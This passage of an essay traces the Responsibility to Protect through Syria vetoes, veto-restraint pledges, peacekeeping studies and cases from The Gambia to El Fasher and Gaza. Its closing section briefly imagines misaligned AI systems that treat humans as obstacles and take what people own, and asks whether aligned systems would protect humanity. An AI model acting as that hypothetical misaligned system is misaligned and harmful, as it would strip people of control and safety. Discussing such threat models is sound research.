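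In April the Council did agree to send up to 300 unarmed observers to monitor a ceasefire that Kofi Annan had negotiated as envoy of the UN and the Arab League, but the fighting got so bad that they stopped patrolling in mid-June. Western members then proposed to extend the mission by 45 days and to threaten sanctions if Assad did not pull his heavy weapons out of the towns within ten days. Churkin said on 19 July that this could open the way to military intervention. Britain's ambassador answered that nobody could read the draft that way, since it did not invoke Article 42 of the Charter, which covers the use of force. The UN summary of the 19 July meeting shows that India voted for the draft. The Council extended the observer mission for one final month, and Annan resigned in August.

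| Date | What the draft would have done | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2011 | Condemn the crackdown and warn of possible measures | 9 | China, Russia | Brazil, India, Lebanon, South Africa |
| 4 February 2012 | Back the Arab League's peace plan | 13 | China, Russia | None |
| 19 July 2012 | Extend the observer mission and threaten sanctions | 11 | China, Russia | Pakistan, South Africa |

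France's ambassador put the death toll at more than 17,000 by the third vote. In August the General Assembly voted 133 to 12 for a resolution deploring the Council's failure to agree.

### Whether Libya caused the deadlock

Russian leaders said that Libya influenced their position on Syria. *Libya and the Responsibility to Protect* (Adams, 2014) reports that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, insisted Russia would not let anyone reproduce the Libyan experience in Syria. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, made much the same point in a newspaper article three weeks after the February veto. A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, defended that veto by accusing NATO of abusing its mandate in Libya. Some of the press accepted this explanation. *A Divided Security Council Leads Syria into U.N. Dead End* (Global Issues, 2012) described the July veto as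 a message that the UN would not help to oust Assad as it had helped to oust Gaddafi.

The most detailed reply comes from Global Observatory, a website of the International Peace Institute. It points out that China had never raised Libya in its formal statements on Syria to the Security Council, that Russia raised it inconsistently, and that South Africa was the only other member to raise it. Several governments that had criticised NATO still voted for the vetoed draft resolutions.

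Two details in that article look wrong. It lists Brazil among the governments that supported vetoed drafts, but Brazil left the Council at the end of 2011 and had abstained on the only one it voted on. It also says that Russia's complaints about Libya reached new heights in July 2012, but the UN's summary of Churkin's speech that day does not mention Libya, although Syria's delegate did. The example of India is better supported. Its ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, had called NATO the "armed wing" of the Council and said that its aim had shifted from protecting Benghazi to overthrowing the government. He still voted for both 2012 drafts, explaining in February that the text did not call for a military option. So a government could be angry about Libya and still support pressure on Assad.

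Ambassadors' statements in the Security Council are weaker evidence than their votes. Russia did not mention Libya when it explained its February 2012 veto, but Putin brought up Libya within the month.

Russia and China had also vetoed resolutions of this kind well before the Libyan war. In January 2007 they blocked a draft that called on Myanmar's military government to stop attacking civilians in minority areas and to free political prisoners. In July 2008, after a violent presidential election in Zimbabwe, they blocked an arms embargo on the country, along with travel bans and asset freezes for Robert Mugabe and his associates. Both times they argued that the crisis was an internal matter and did not threaten international peace. South Africa voted against both drafts, and Gaddafi's Libya, which was on the Security Council in 2008, voted against the one on Zimbabwe. South Africa's record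 fits poorly with Evans's claim, because the country was more willing to criticise Syria's government in February 2012 than it had been to criticise Myanmar's or Zimbabwe's.

Russia had a military stake in Syria that it did not have in Libya. The Libyan and Syrian governments both bought Russian weapons, but Assad's also let the Russian navy use a servicing point in the port of Tartus. The World Socialist Web Site (2011), a partisan outlet but accurate on this point, noted that it was Russia's only military facility outside the former Soviet Union. IDSA's *Reading the Veto on Syria*, a commentary from an Indian defence institute, suggests that the October draft's language on arms supplies might have hurt Russia and China, since both were supplying Syria. In September 2015 Russia sent its own air force to fight for Assad, which objections to NATO alone would not explain.

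The later vetoes are even harder to blame on Libya. Russia had cast 13 on Syria by September 2019, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia's 13 UN Security Council vetoes on Syria* (2019), and 18 by July 2023. China joined ten of them. In May 2014 Russia and China blocked a French draft that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* records that Russia accused Western governments of hypocrisy because they did not want the court to look at Iraq. Russia later blocked drafts on ceasefires in Aleppo and on investigations of chemical attacks. The fourteenth veto, in December 2019, blocked a draft that would have let UN aid convoys use two crossings in Turkey and one in Iraq for another year, as The Jerusalem Post's *Russia backed by China casts 14th UN veto on Syria* reports. Russia had offered to allow only the Turkish crossings, for six months.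 It is hard to see how extending these aid deliveries could have led to a NATO air campaign.

Still, Russia had some reason to worry about military intervention in 2011. In Libya the Council had gone from sanctions to force in three weeks. Force had needed a separate vote, so Russia could have accepted sanctions on Syria and vetoed anything further. But the United States and Britain had justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by Council resolutions more than a decade old, and a government that remembered this might reasonably have refused any text under Chapter VII. That would explain the July veto better than the February one, because the February draft was not under Chapter VII.

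The Security Council referred to R2P more often after the Libyan intervention than before it, which suggests that Libya had not discredited the doctrine generally. According to Adams, who then ran the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, four resolutions referred to R2P in the five years before the intervention and eleven did so in the three years or less after it. Global Observatory's slightly different count is four references in 65 months and then ten resolutions in 33 months, or about five times as many per month. The later resolutions dealt with Côte d'Ivoire, Yemen, Mali, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, among others.

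These numbers show that governments remained comfortable with the phrase, but not that they were still willing to use force against a state that objected. Most of the references reminded a government of its own duty or supported peacekeepers the government had accepted. The Council authorised force in Côte d'Ivoire two weeks after the Libya vote, but in support of a president it recognised as the winner of an election. The Council has not since authorised outside powers to attack a functioning government in order to protect that government's people.

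Libya therefore seems to have been a minor cause of the Syria vetoes. Russia would probably have cast them anyway, though Libya gave it a better argument and led some respected governments to abstain in October 2011. Libya may have done more to prevent a second mandate for force, but none of the vetoed Syria drafts would have authorised force, and Western governments were reluctant to use it even without the Council's approval. Patrick's *R2P on Life Support* listed what had made Libya easier: a dictator whom other Arab governments despised, a small population, little strategic importance and terrain that suited aircraft. Patrick thought an American war in Syria could have had enormous costs. After Assad's forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, the British parliament voted against air strikes, and President Obama called off American strikes in return for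 a deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

### Rules for the protector

Brazil made the main attempt to repair the damage that the Libya intervention had done to the doctrine. In September 2011 its president, Dilma Rousseff, told the General Assembly that people talked a lot about the responsibility to protect but little about responsibility while protecting. Her government expanded the remark into a short paper that November.

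The paper proposed that states should exhaust peaceful means first and apply the three pillars in strict chronological order. Only the Security Council, or in exceptional cases the General Assembly, could authorise force. Interveners would have to stay within the mandate and cause no more harm than they set out to prevent. They would also have to report to the Council, which would monitor how they carried out its resolutions and hold them to account. This reporting duty was the main new element. Much of the rest repeated the 2001 commission's tests, which governments had dropped in 2005.

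Several Western governments disliked the ordering of the pillars, and Ban Ki-moon's 2009 report had expressly rejected any set sequence. Patrick objected that early action is often the best way to prevent atrocities, so allowing force only after everything else has failed can lead to more deaths. Brazil later said that it had meant a logical order, not a timetable, which answered most of the criticism. But Brazil had left the Council by then and gradually stopped campaigning for the idea.

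The monitoring proposal deserved more attention than it got. Welsh, who had recently served as the UN's special adviser on R2P, made a similar suggestion in 2016. In *The Responsibility to Protect after Libya & Syria*, she proposed regular reports to the Council and "sunset clauses" that would force it to review each mission. If Resolution 1973's authority for the Libyan intervention had lapsed after 90 days, it would have run out in mid-June, about ten weeks before Tripoli fell, and Russia could have vetoed its renewal. NATO would have had to negotiate, or else stick closely enough to protecting civilians to keep Russia's consent.

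The drawback is that a perpetrator can wait for the deadline to pass. Gaddafi might have held out until June. Permanent members that expect to do the fighting have little reason to give a rival this kind of control, and none of them has pushed for it.

In 2012 Ruan Zongze, a scholar at a think tank attached to China's foreign ministry, proposed a Chinese version called "responsible protection". Under his proposal, outsiders could intervene only with the Security Council's authorisation and after exhausting diplomacy. They would have to protect innocent people rather than a particular party or armed force, avoid trying to overthrow the government, accept UN supervision, and help to rebuild afterwards. China's government never formally adopted the proposal. The rule against protecting an armed force would have prohibited most of what NATO did in Libya after March. The proposal offers nothing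 to a population in Syria's position, because any permanent member of the Council could still veto an intervention.

### Pledges to restrain the veto

The 2001 commission and the 2004 panel had both asked the permanent members not to use the veto over mass atrocities, but the 2005 summit did not adopt the idea. France revived it in October 2013, when its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed that the five members voluntarily give up the veto in such cases. The Secretary-General would decide whether a case qualified if at least 50 states asked him to. Fabius made an exception for a permanent member's vital national interests, as the commission had, and Russia could plausibly have claimed such an interest in Syria. Mexico joined France in sponsoring the proposal as a political declaration in 2015, and more than 100 states have since supported it.

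That October a group of smaller states led by Liechtenstein issued a separate Code of Conduct, open to any state that might sit on the Council. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution that aims to end or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code has no exception for vital interests, but it appoints no one to decide when it applies, and each signatory judges for itself whether a draft is credible. More than 120 states have signed.

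France and Britain are the only permanent members to have signed the code, and France alone supports the French and Mexican declaration. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so the only permanent members that have promised restraint are the two that were not using the veto. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2025) lists 41 vetoes by Russia, 27 by the United States and 18 by China between 1990 and September 2025. The 2026 edition adds one more each for Russia and China. President Biden said in 2022 that permanent members should keep the veto for rare and extraordinary situations, but the United States then vetoed six drafts on the war in Gaza between 2023 and 2025.

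The one procedural change came in April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of every veto and to invite the state responsible to explain itself. This makes a veto slightly more embarrassing to cast. Welsh had predicted in 2016 that casting a veto would become more politically damaging even if the French proposal failed, and that alternatives such as the Assembly's emergency sessions might gain legitimacy. She was probably right about the direction, but Russia and the United States have both been willing to cast vetoes anyway.

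### Five problems with preventive intervention

Roland Paris, a Canadian political scientist, thought that critics and defenders of the Libyan war were arguing about symptoms. He published a long article on the subject in 2014 and summarised it in CIPS's *Is It Possible to Meet ‘The Responsibility to Protect’?* (2014). He argued that any military action to prevent atrocities runs into five problems, however well its leaders behave:

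- Governments act from mixed motives. Without some self-interest they may not finish what they start, but self-interest makes people doubt that the rescue is genuine. The Rwandan rebels distrusted France's 1994 operation for this reason.
- Success is a massacre that did not happen, and nobody can observe one. The argument over how many people Gaddafi's army would have killed in Benghazi has gone on for fifteen years.
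- The harm that interveners do is conspicuous. The 34 people whom NATO killed at Majer have names, while the people it may have saved in Benghazi do not.
- It is hard to know when to stop. NATO removed the immediate danger to Benghazi in about a day, but if it had gone home Gaddafi could have sent his tanks back. Keeping people safe required more than the original mission, and so the mission grew.
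- Outsiders will help some populations and not others. In August 2014 American aircraft attacked Islamic State fighters who had trapped members of the Yazidi minority in north-western Iraq. People reasonably asked why the Yazidis deserved this when civilians in Syria, South Sudan and the Central African Republic did not.

The first four problems will make an intervention look bad even when it works, but if states don't intervene, R2P looks hollow. Paris concluded that R2P was unlikely to become a reliable way of preventing atrocities, though not that every intervention must fail.

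The counterfactual problem is probably the most serious, and it gets worse the earlier outsiders act. People can compare the death rate before and after an intervention if killing is already under way, but outsiders who intervene before it starts, which would save the most lives, have almost no evidence that they prevented anything. Hehir (2015), a British critic of R2P, found that peaceful prevention faces a related difficulty because so many factors may contribute to atrocities that nobody can identify a definite trigger.

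The other problems are less specific to R2P than Paris suggested. Police forces and aid agencies also have mixed motives and help some people before others. Rescuing the Yazidis did not make anyone in South Sudan less safe.

Four scholars answered Paris in the journal *International Peacekeeping*, among them Ramesh Thakur, a member of the 2001 commission, and Robert Pape, and Paris wrote a rejoinder. In a separate 2015 article, Alex Bellamy, who had answered Kuperman on moral hazard, argued that in its first ten years R2P had gone from a controversial idea that governments seldom used to a norm that they used almost habitually. If Paris's trap worked as described, Libya and Syria should have discredited R2P from both sides, and governments should have dropped it. Governments instead kept using it, mostly for diplomacy, sanctions and peacekeeping. This is a good reply to Paris on R2P as a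 whole, but a weaker one on military intervention, which was his actual subject.

### A duty of conduct

Welsh defended R2P, arguing that it imposes, at a minimum, a "duty of conduct" on states and international bodies to identify when atrocity crimes are happening or imminent, and to deliberate on how each of them can and should respond. In her view, R2P cannot dictate a particular response to every atrocity, and a consistent pattern of military intervention is the wrong test of it. R2P also makes inaction more damaging to a government's reputation.

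Even establishing who committed an atrocity can be slow. In May 2012 attackers killed more than 100 people, about half of them children, in the Syrian town of Houla. A UN commission of inquiry could not at first determine who was responsible. Its next report blamed government forces and allied militia, but by then Russia and China had vetoed a third Security Council resolution on Syria.

Some responses to atrocities do fail Welsh's standard. The Security Council never held a formal meeting on Sri Lanka in 2009, and in 1994 UN officials did not pass on Dallaire's warning about Rwanda. Over Syria, however, governments met repeatedly, commissioned investigations and debated what to do, and most of them could claim to have done their duty even though more than 250,000 Syrians were dead by the time she wrote.

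She also reported a harsher criticism, that R2P had made matters worse by raising people's hopes of rescue. Syrian protesters did hope for rescue, and they named their demonstrations of 9 September 2011 the "Friday of International Protection". Kuperman has argued that NATO's help for the Libyan rebels encouraged Syrians to take up arms that summer. Repression explains at least as much of the turn to arms, since many of the first rebels were soldiers who had deserted after their commanders ordered them to fire on crowds.

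## What has protected civilians since 2013, and what has not

The arguments over Rwanda, Libya and Syria all depend on guesses about what would have happened if outsiders had acted differently. Political scientists have tried to rely less on guesses by comparing many wars. Most of these studies are about UN peacekeepers, partly because the UN records how many it has in each country every month.

### Troop numbers and civilian deaths

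*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly numbers of UN troops, police and observers with monthly counts of civilians killed in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Earlier studies had often recorded only whether a mission existed, so a few unarmed observers in Burundi counted the same as 30,000 soldiers in Somalia. The data covered 36 conflicts, twelve of which had UN missions, according to a post by Shannon about the article.

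Fewer civilians died where the UN had more troops and police. In the model, a typical conflict has around 100 civilian deaths a month with no UN troops and only a few with 8,000. Killings tended to rise with the number of unarmed observers. One possible reason is that fighters expect troops to follow the observers and try to gain ground first.

The UN chooses where its troops go, so if it sends them mostly to wars that are already calming down, they will look effective even if they do nothing. The political scientist Matthew Kocher reanalysed the same data and found little evidence that peacekeepers had reduced the killing, because violence usually fell before they arrived. Chae, in *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*, sides with the original article, whose results held when its model allowed for the Security Council's vote to create a mission. This only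 partly answers Kocher, since fighters can see a mission coming during the months of negotiation before the vote.

Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, dealt with the problem by finding something that changes troop numbers but is unrelated to how bad a war is. African states take turns on the Council, and its presidency rotates monthly among its members in alphabetical order. When a state from a particular part of Africa has a seat or the presidency, the Council sends more peacekeepers to wars in that area. Carnegie and Mikulaschek could therefore test whether fewer civilians died where the rotation had brought extra troops.

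Ratner reports in *Peacekeeping Work* that every 100 extra peacekeepers prevented about 12 civilian casualties a month when the increase resulted from a state holding a Security Council seat, and about 17 when it resulted from a state holding the Council presidency. The method assumes that a state on the Council helps its neighbours mainly through peacekeepers. The state could also help them through mediation or sanctions, and the article's appendix includes data on both.

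These figures cannot apply to every war. According to the appendix to *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, the average conflict in the data had about 45 civilian deaths a month, so by these estimates 400 extra peacekeepers would have prevented all of them. But missions many times that size have operated in countries where the killing continued. The estimates probably describe places where a few hundred more soldiers made an unusually large difference. The data also leave out the Rwandan genocide as an outlier, because it accounts for nearly four times as many deaths as all the other months combined. The results are better evidence about ordinary civil wars than about the kind of event that led governments to adopt R2P.

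The other limit is that peacekeepers may do little to stop governments from killing civilians. Carnegie and Mikulaschek found that peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels but had almost no effect on killings by governments. Ratner's explanation is that a mission needs the host government's permission to stay, so it has reason to be harder on the rebels. Some other studies find fewer government killings where the UN has more troops, so the question is not settled. If Carnegie and Mikulaschek are right, peacekeeping is weakest against the perpetrators that R2P was mainly meant to address.

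Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, in *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, report a similar pattern for soldiers and rebels killed in battle. Fighting between a government and a rebel group killed almost 22 combatants a month when there were no UN troops, and about six when there were 10,000. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and thought the main finding held up despite well-known problems with the research. They wanted researchers to move on to how, when and why peacekeeping works.

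### What the extra soldiers did

Until April 2003 the UN had fewer than ten observers for about four million people in Ituri, a district in eastern Congo. That spring it sent some 700 Uruguayan soldiers to Bunia, the district capital, where ethnic militias were fighting for control. The Uruguayans were trained and equipped for guard duty, and could do little except shelter people who reached their headquarters and the airport. A European force then calmed the town but insisted on leaving after three months.

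By November the UN had about 4,500 troops in Ituri, with attack helicopters and armoured vehicles, stationed in the capital and seven other places. Militias tested them at once, killing 65 civilians in early October and attacking UN staff twenty times in two months. The peacekeepers increased their patrols and searches in response. In February 2005 a militia killed nine peacekeepers in an ambush, and the UN force destroyed the militia's headquarters, killing 50 to 60 fighters. The UN then ordered all the militias to disarm, and about 15,000 fighters eventually did. Extremists in Rwanda had got rid of the Belgian contingent by killing ten of its soldiers. The same tactic failed in Ituri because the UN force was larger and its commanders were willing to fight.

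The UN also protected people in South Sudan by letting them into its bases when civil war broke out in December 2013, whereas Dutch peacekeepers had shut most of the refugees out of their base at Srebrenica. At the peak, more than 200,000 people were living on or beside the bases in South Sudan. But in February 2016 fighters broke into the camp at Malakal and killed about 30 people while the peacekeepers hesitated, and UN troops did little for civilians outside the fences. Still, many of the people in the camps would probably have died without that shelter.

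*In Search of Lost Peace*, a working paper by Zeng (2025), divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and followed them from 1994 to 2020. Fighting became less likely where the UN deployed. When the troops withdrew, deaths from conflict rose, and night-time lights gave little sign that local economies had recovered. Zeng also found that a 2013 mandate letting UN troops in Congo attack armed groups reduced fighting between armed groups but did little to protect civilians.

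### Interventions by force

The evidence on humanitarian intervention is much thinner. *Practices and outcomes of humanitarian military interventions* (Gromes and Dembinski 2019) introduced a data set of every such operation between 1946 and 2015. The data set, from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), counts interventions by their declared aim of reducing violence, including those to which the government had consented. *A Humanitarian Milestone?* (Gromes 2019) compares Kosovo with the other interventions. The violence in Kosovo ended two and a half months after NATO began bombing, which was unusually quick. PRIF found that more than two-thirds of the violent emergencies were still going on a year after outsiders intervened. But Kosovo also had the largest increase in the death rate of any completed intervention.

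Saeed (2022), in *Conflict escalation during neutral and biased humanitarian military interventions*, used the same data, extended to 2019, to ask whether it matters whom the interveners fight. He compared average daily deaths before and during each operation. His tables give both figures for 32 of them:

| Whom the interveners opposed | Operations | Daily deaths fell | Daily deaths rose |
|---|---|---|---|
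| Violent groups on all sides | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Mainly the government | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Mainly the rebels | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Neutral operations did best. This agrees with the models of Kydd and Straus, in which a rescuer that favours one side encourages that side to keep fighting. When Saeed compared these countries with others at war and controlled for income, population and past conflict, neutral operations were still associated with less violence, and operations against rebels were associated with more. The results for operations against governments were mixed.

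The table probably makes intervention look more effective than it was. Outsiders tend to arrive when a war is at its worst, and deaths would often have fallen anyway. Rwanda counts as a neutral success because daily deaths fell from about 5,500 to about 730, but the killers had murdered most of their victims before the French troops arrived. Libya also counts as a success, because daily deaths fell from about 12 to about 8. Eight deaths a day over the 226-day campaign comes to roughly 1,800, but Kuperman puts the toll for the same months at 7,000 or more. Even if Saeed's figures are right, a daily average doesn't show whether NATO made the war longer, which is the main charge against it.

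*Could humanitarian intervention fuel the conflict instead of ending it?* examines the risk of state collapse. At its peak, the estimated risk was about 38 per cent for countries with an intervention and 19 per cent for those without one, but the difference was not clearly significant. Statistics cannot show much more than this, because there are only a few dozen operations to study and they differ greatly.

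### The Gambia, 2017

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia for 22 years when he lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded, then changed his mind a week later. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent several presidents to persuade him to step down and assembled about 7,000 troops, most of them from Senegal, which surrounds The Gambia except at the coast.

On 19 January 2017 Barrow was sworn in at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The Security Council unanimously backed him the same day. It supported the bloc's efforts, by political means first, but did not authorise force. Troops crossed the border that evening, then paused for a last round of talks. The head of the Gambian army said he would not make his men fight. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January, with assurances from the UN and the African organisations about his safety and property. Tens of thousands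 of people who had fled to Senegal went home.

Supporters of R2P often cite the Gambian case, although it fits the doctrine poorly. Jammeh's government had tortured and murdered opponents, and a truth commission later held him responsible for some 240 deaths, but no mass killing was under way. The neighbours were enforcing an election result, and Barrow's consent gave them a legal basis that did not depend on R2P. The operation is more useful as evidence of what makes a rescue easy. Jammeh had a tiny army and no powerful ally, he could leave safely, and Senegal would have had to house the refugees if he stayed. Two years later, Barrow's government sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya.

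### Myanmar, 2017

The Rohingya had none of those advantages. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked about 30 police posts and an army base in western Myanmar. The army, which had been building up troops in the area, responded by killing and raping civilians and burning hundreds of villages. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières surveyed refugees in Bangladesh and estimated that at least 6,700 people had died violently in the first month.

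China, which shares a border with Myanmar and has large investments there, resisted Council action. The Council issued a formal statement in November, after most of the Rohingya had fled, and did not pass a resolution on Myanmar until December 2022. No state proposed sending troops. Bangladesh helped most by letting the refugees in, which probably saved more lives than any diplomacy did.

The UN had been in the country throughout. In 2019 Gert Rosenthal, a former Guatemalan foreign minister, reviewed its conduct and found much the same failing that Petrie had found in Sri Lanka. Officials who wanted to keep working with the government for the sake of aid and development had clashed with those who wanted to denounce it, and nobody had settled the dispute. The generals who ran the campaign kept their posts, and in 2021 they overthrew the elected government. According to the United Nations'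 *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (2026), Myanmar's delegate, who still represents the overthrown government, told the General Assembly in July 2026 that more than 8,000 people had died since the coup and 3.7 million had lost their homes. He asked for a Chapter VII resolution.

### El Fasher, 2025

Few massacres have come with as much warning as the one in El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. In April 2023 Sudan's army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed militias of the earlier Darfur war. A UN expert panel estimated that the RSF and its allies killed 10,000 to 15,000 people that year in the city of El Geneina, most of them Masalit, a non-Arab group. The joint UN and African Union force might have stood in the RSF's way, but the Security Council had ended its mandate in December 2020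 with the agreement of Sudan's government.

By the spring of 2024 the RSF was closing in on El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur that it did not hold. In April the American ambassador to the UN warned that a large-scale massacre was near. On 13 June the Council voted fourteen to none, with Russia abstaining, to pass Resolution 2736, which demanded that the RSF end the siege and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ideas on protecting civilians. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Sudan called for a force to protect civilians, but in October Guterres reported that conditions did not exist for a UN force to deploy successfully. In November Russia vetoed a draft resolution that called on both sides to stop fighting and protect civilians. All fourteen other members, including China, had supported it.

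The siege lasted about eighteen months. Researchers at Yale University published satellite images of the earth wall the RSF was building around the city. By August 2025 about 260,000 people were still inside, half of them children, and some were eating animal feed. Only the army garrison and local armed groups protected them, and the city fell on 26 October.

RSF fighters killed people in their homes, on the roads out and in the last working hospital, and filmed some of the murders. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days and thought the true number was higher. In February 2026 the fact-finding mission reported that the RSF's conduct bore the hallmarks of genocide against the Zaghawa and the Fur, two of Darfur's non-Arab peoples.

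The RSF depended on outside supplies. In January 2024 the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur said there were credible reports that the United Arab Emirates was flying it weapons through Chad. The Emirates deny it. (Egypt, Iran and Turkey have helped the army, which has also bombed markets and starved civilians.) Under the reasoning in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a state that arms the killers has the heaviest duty to restrain them. Sudan sued the Emirates on that basis in 2025, but the International Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention on condition that the Court could not hear disputes against them. The United States had declared in January 2025 that the RSF was committing genocide and sanctioned its leader, but neither it nor any European government was willing to damage relations with the Emirates over the weapons.

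Stopping the flights seems to be the clearest missed chance of the case, since it was the least demanding option left and would have needed no soldiers. Breaking the siege would have taken many thousands of soldiers and a long supply line, and no government offered any troops. Stopping the flights might still not have saved the city, because the RSF also sells gold and could have bought arms elsewhere.

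Prosecution did not deter the RSF either. On 6 October 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted a Janjaweed commander, Ali Kushayb, of crimes in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. Twenty days later the RSF captured El Fasher. A conviction that comes two decades after the crimes is probably too late to deter a commander who expects to win within a month.

### Gaza and the charge of selectivity

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. By the end of 2025 Israel's campaign in response had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, whose count does not separate fighters from civilians. In January 2024, in a case brought by South Africa, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts. The Court has not yet decided the case. Food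 experts working with the UN confirmed a famine in part of Gaza in August 2025. The following month a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide, a finding Israel rejects.

Outside military intervention to protect civilians in Gaza was never likely. Israel has nuclear weapons, and the commission that devised R2P had accepted that requiring a reasonable prospect of success would rule out war against strong states. The United States could put pressure on Israel because it supplied much of the country's weaponry, but it vetoed ceasefire resolutions until President Trump pushed both sides into a truce in October 2025. The Security Council then authorised an international force for Gaza, with Russia and China abstaining.

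Defenders of R2P usually answer complaints about selectivity by saying that failing to help everyone is no reason to help no one. That answer works for the Yazidis and South Sudan, but much less well for Gaza and El Fasher, where governments that had signed the 2005 agreement were arming one of the parties or were friendly with the government that was. In those cases, critics can say that the great powers choose whom to expose as well as whom to protect. Suriname told the Assembly in July 2026 that responses should follow the gravity of a situation rather than geopolitical considerations, and Indonesia accused Israel of ethnic cleansing and annexation. Cuba's delegate objected to the principle itself, saying that no clear criteria settle who decides when R2P applies. He described the American blockade of his country as an example of humanitarian aims being used as a pretext.

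### Whether the norm is hollow

The British critic Aidan Hehir gives the most thorough version of this complaint in *Hollow Norms and the Responsibility to Protect* (2019). He argues that governments support R2P because it does not constrain them. The 2005 text is vague and leaves each decision to the Council, so a state can praise the principle every year and never break it, and even states that persecute their own people can endorse it. In his view, counting references to R2P in resolutions is a poor way to measure progress, and R2P's supporters have mistaken agreement about words for a change in behaviour.

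Bellamy, Welsh and others reply that force was always the smallest part of the doctrine. R2P has given officials a reason to look specifically for atrocity risks, which ordinary conflict monitoring can miss. The UN has a standard list of risk factors, and several dozen governments have appointed an official, known as a focal point, to coordinate prevention. Since 2011 the Human Rights Council has appointed investigators to examine abuses in Libya, Syria, Myanmar, Sudan and elsewhere. Gambia relied on their evidence when it brought its genocide case against Myanmar.

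It's hard to say how much of that R2P caused. The UN investigated atrocities before 2005, and some of these inquiries would presumably have happened anyway. Successful prevention also leaves little to observe, as Paris pointed out, so Hehir cannot show that the warnings never worked. But El Fasher is strong evidence for Hehir's side. Almost everything the doctrine's defenders list was in place there, including the warnings, an embargo, a Council demand and an inquiry, and none of it stopped the RSF. Rwanda's delegate told the Assembly in 2026 that the main problem was now "the absence of early action". He had a point, but the Council had demanded in February 2025 that Rwanda withdraw its own troops from eastern Congo, where they were supporting a rebel group.

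Hehir's argument is weaker where the perpetrator depends on outsiders who want the violence to stop, as in Kenya in 2008 and The Gambia in 2017. Neither country needed R2P very much, but it did no harm and gave the mediators a common language.

### R2P in 2026

Guterres has responded mainly by asking for more prevention. His 2026 report builds on the recommendations of his 2025 report, which marked twenty years since the summit. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General’s 2026 Report on R2P* (2026), he compared early warning to public health, in which officials monitor disease constantly instead of waiting for an epidemic. He wants governments to appoint focal points, protect minorities and independent courts, and look for risks in peaceful years. He also criticised double standards and the intimidation of the International Criminal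 Court's staff. He noted that if the Council fails to act, the General Assembly can consider collective action under "Uniting for Peace", an option the 2005 agreement did not include.

The Assembly debated the report on 6 July 2026. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) counts 50 states and two regional organisations as speakers, on behalf of 89 countries. There were 94 speakers in 2009. Most speakers in 2026 repeated their support for the 2005 text. Twenty, representing 68 states, raised Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory. Very few named any other place, which the Global Centre calls a departure from earlier debates and attributes partly to short speaking times. Outside the Middle East, it lists only Sudan and Ukraine. Eighteen speakers discussed the Council, and most criticised it for failing to act.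 Mexico, speaking also for France, said that 118 states now back their proposal to restrain the veto.

In the debate about genocide and similar crimes, hardly anyone says where they are happening, which gives Hehir's argument some support. The conduct of three permanent members is also more informative than the speeches. In 2021 China and Russia both voted against making R2P a yearly item on the General Assembly's agenda, but the measure passed by 115 votes to 15. China accepts that each state must protect its own people, wants the Security Council to control everything else, and usually defends the government concerned. Russia takes the same position when friendly governments are criticized, but it justified its invasion of Ukraine by alleging a genocide there.

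The United States has spoken in every debate on R2P and has been quicker than the other two to call a massacre genocide. But its support for the institutions involved has shrunk. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN's Peacebuilding Commission and Peacebuilding Fund, which Guterres's report treats as important tools of prevention.

Unpaid American dues have also cut into peacekeeping, the form of protection with the best evidence behind it. The United States is supposed to pay about a quarter of the peacekeeping budget. In October 2025 UN officials said a shortage of money would force them to send home 13,000 to 14,000 of the roughly 50,000 soldiers and police in nine missions. For political reasons, Mali's military rulers expelled another mission in 2023, and the Council voted in August 2025 to end the force in Lebanon on 31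 December 2026. If Zeng's finding holds, some of the places the peacekeepers leave will become deadlier.

Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo once simulated the opposite change, a large expansion of UN peacekeeping. *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* estimated that it could have prevented about 150,000 battle deaths between 2001 and 2013, at a cost of about $17 billion a year, twice what the UN was spending. If the UN had spent the extra $8.5 billion in each of the thirteen years, each death averted would have cost around $740,000. That figure doesn't count deaths from hunger and disease in wartime or the economic damage of the wars. For the year to June 2026, the General Assembly approved about $5.4 billion for peacekeeping.

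## Would AI systems defend humans against other AI systems?

The protectors in all these cases were states or groups of states, and the people they protected were a small part of humanity. Some researchers think that humanity as a whole could one day need a protector. They imagine a world with many AI systems that can carry out long plans without supervision and that together control more wealth, weapons and computing power than people do. Some of these systems are aligned, which means they give weight to human interests. Others are misaligned, and treat humans as obstacles or disregard them. If a misaligned system set out to take what humans own, humans would be too weak to resist alone, and their safety would depend on whether other AI systems stepped in.

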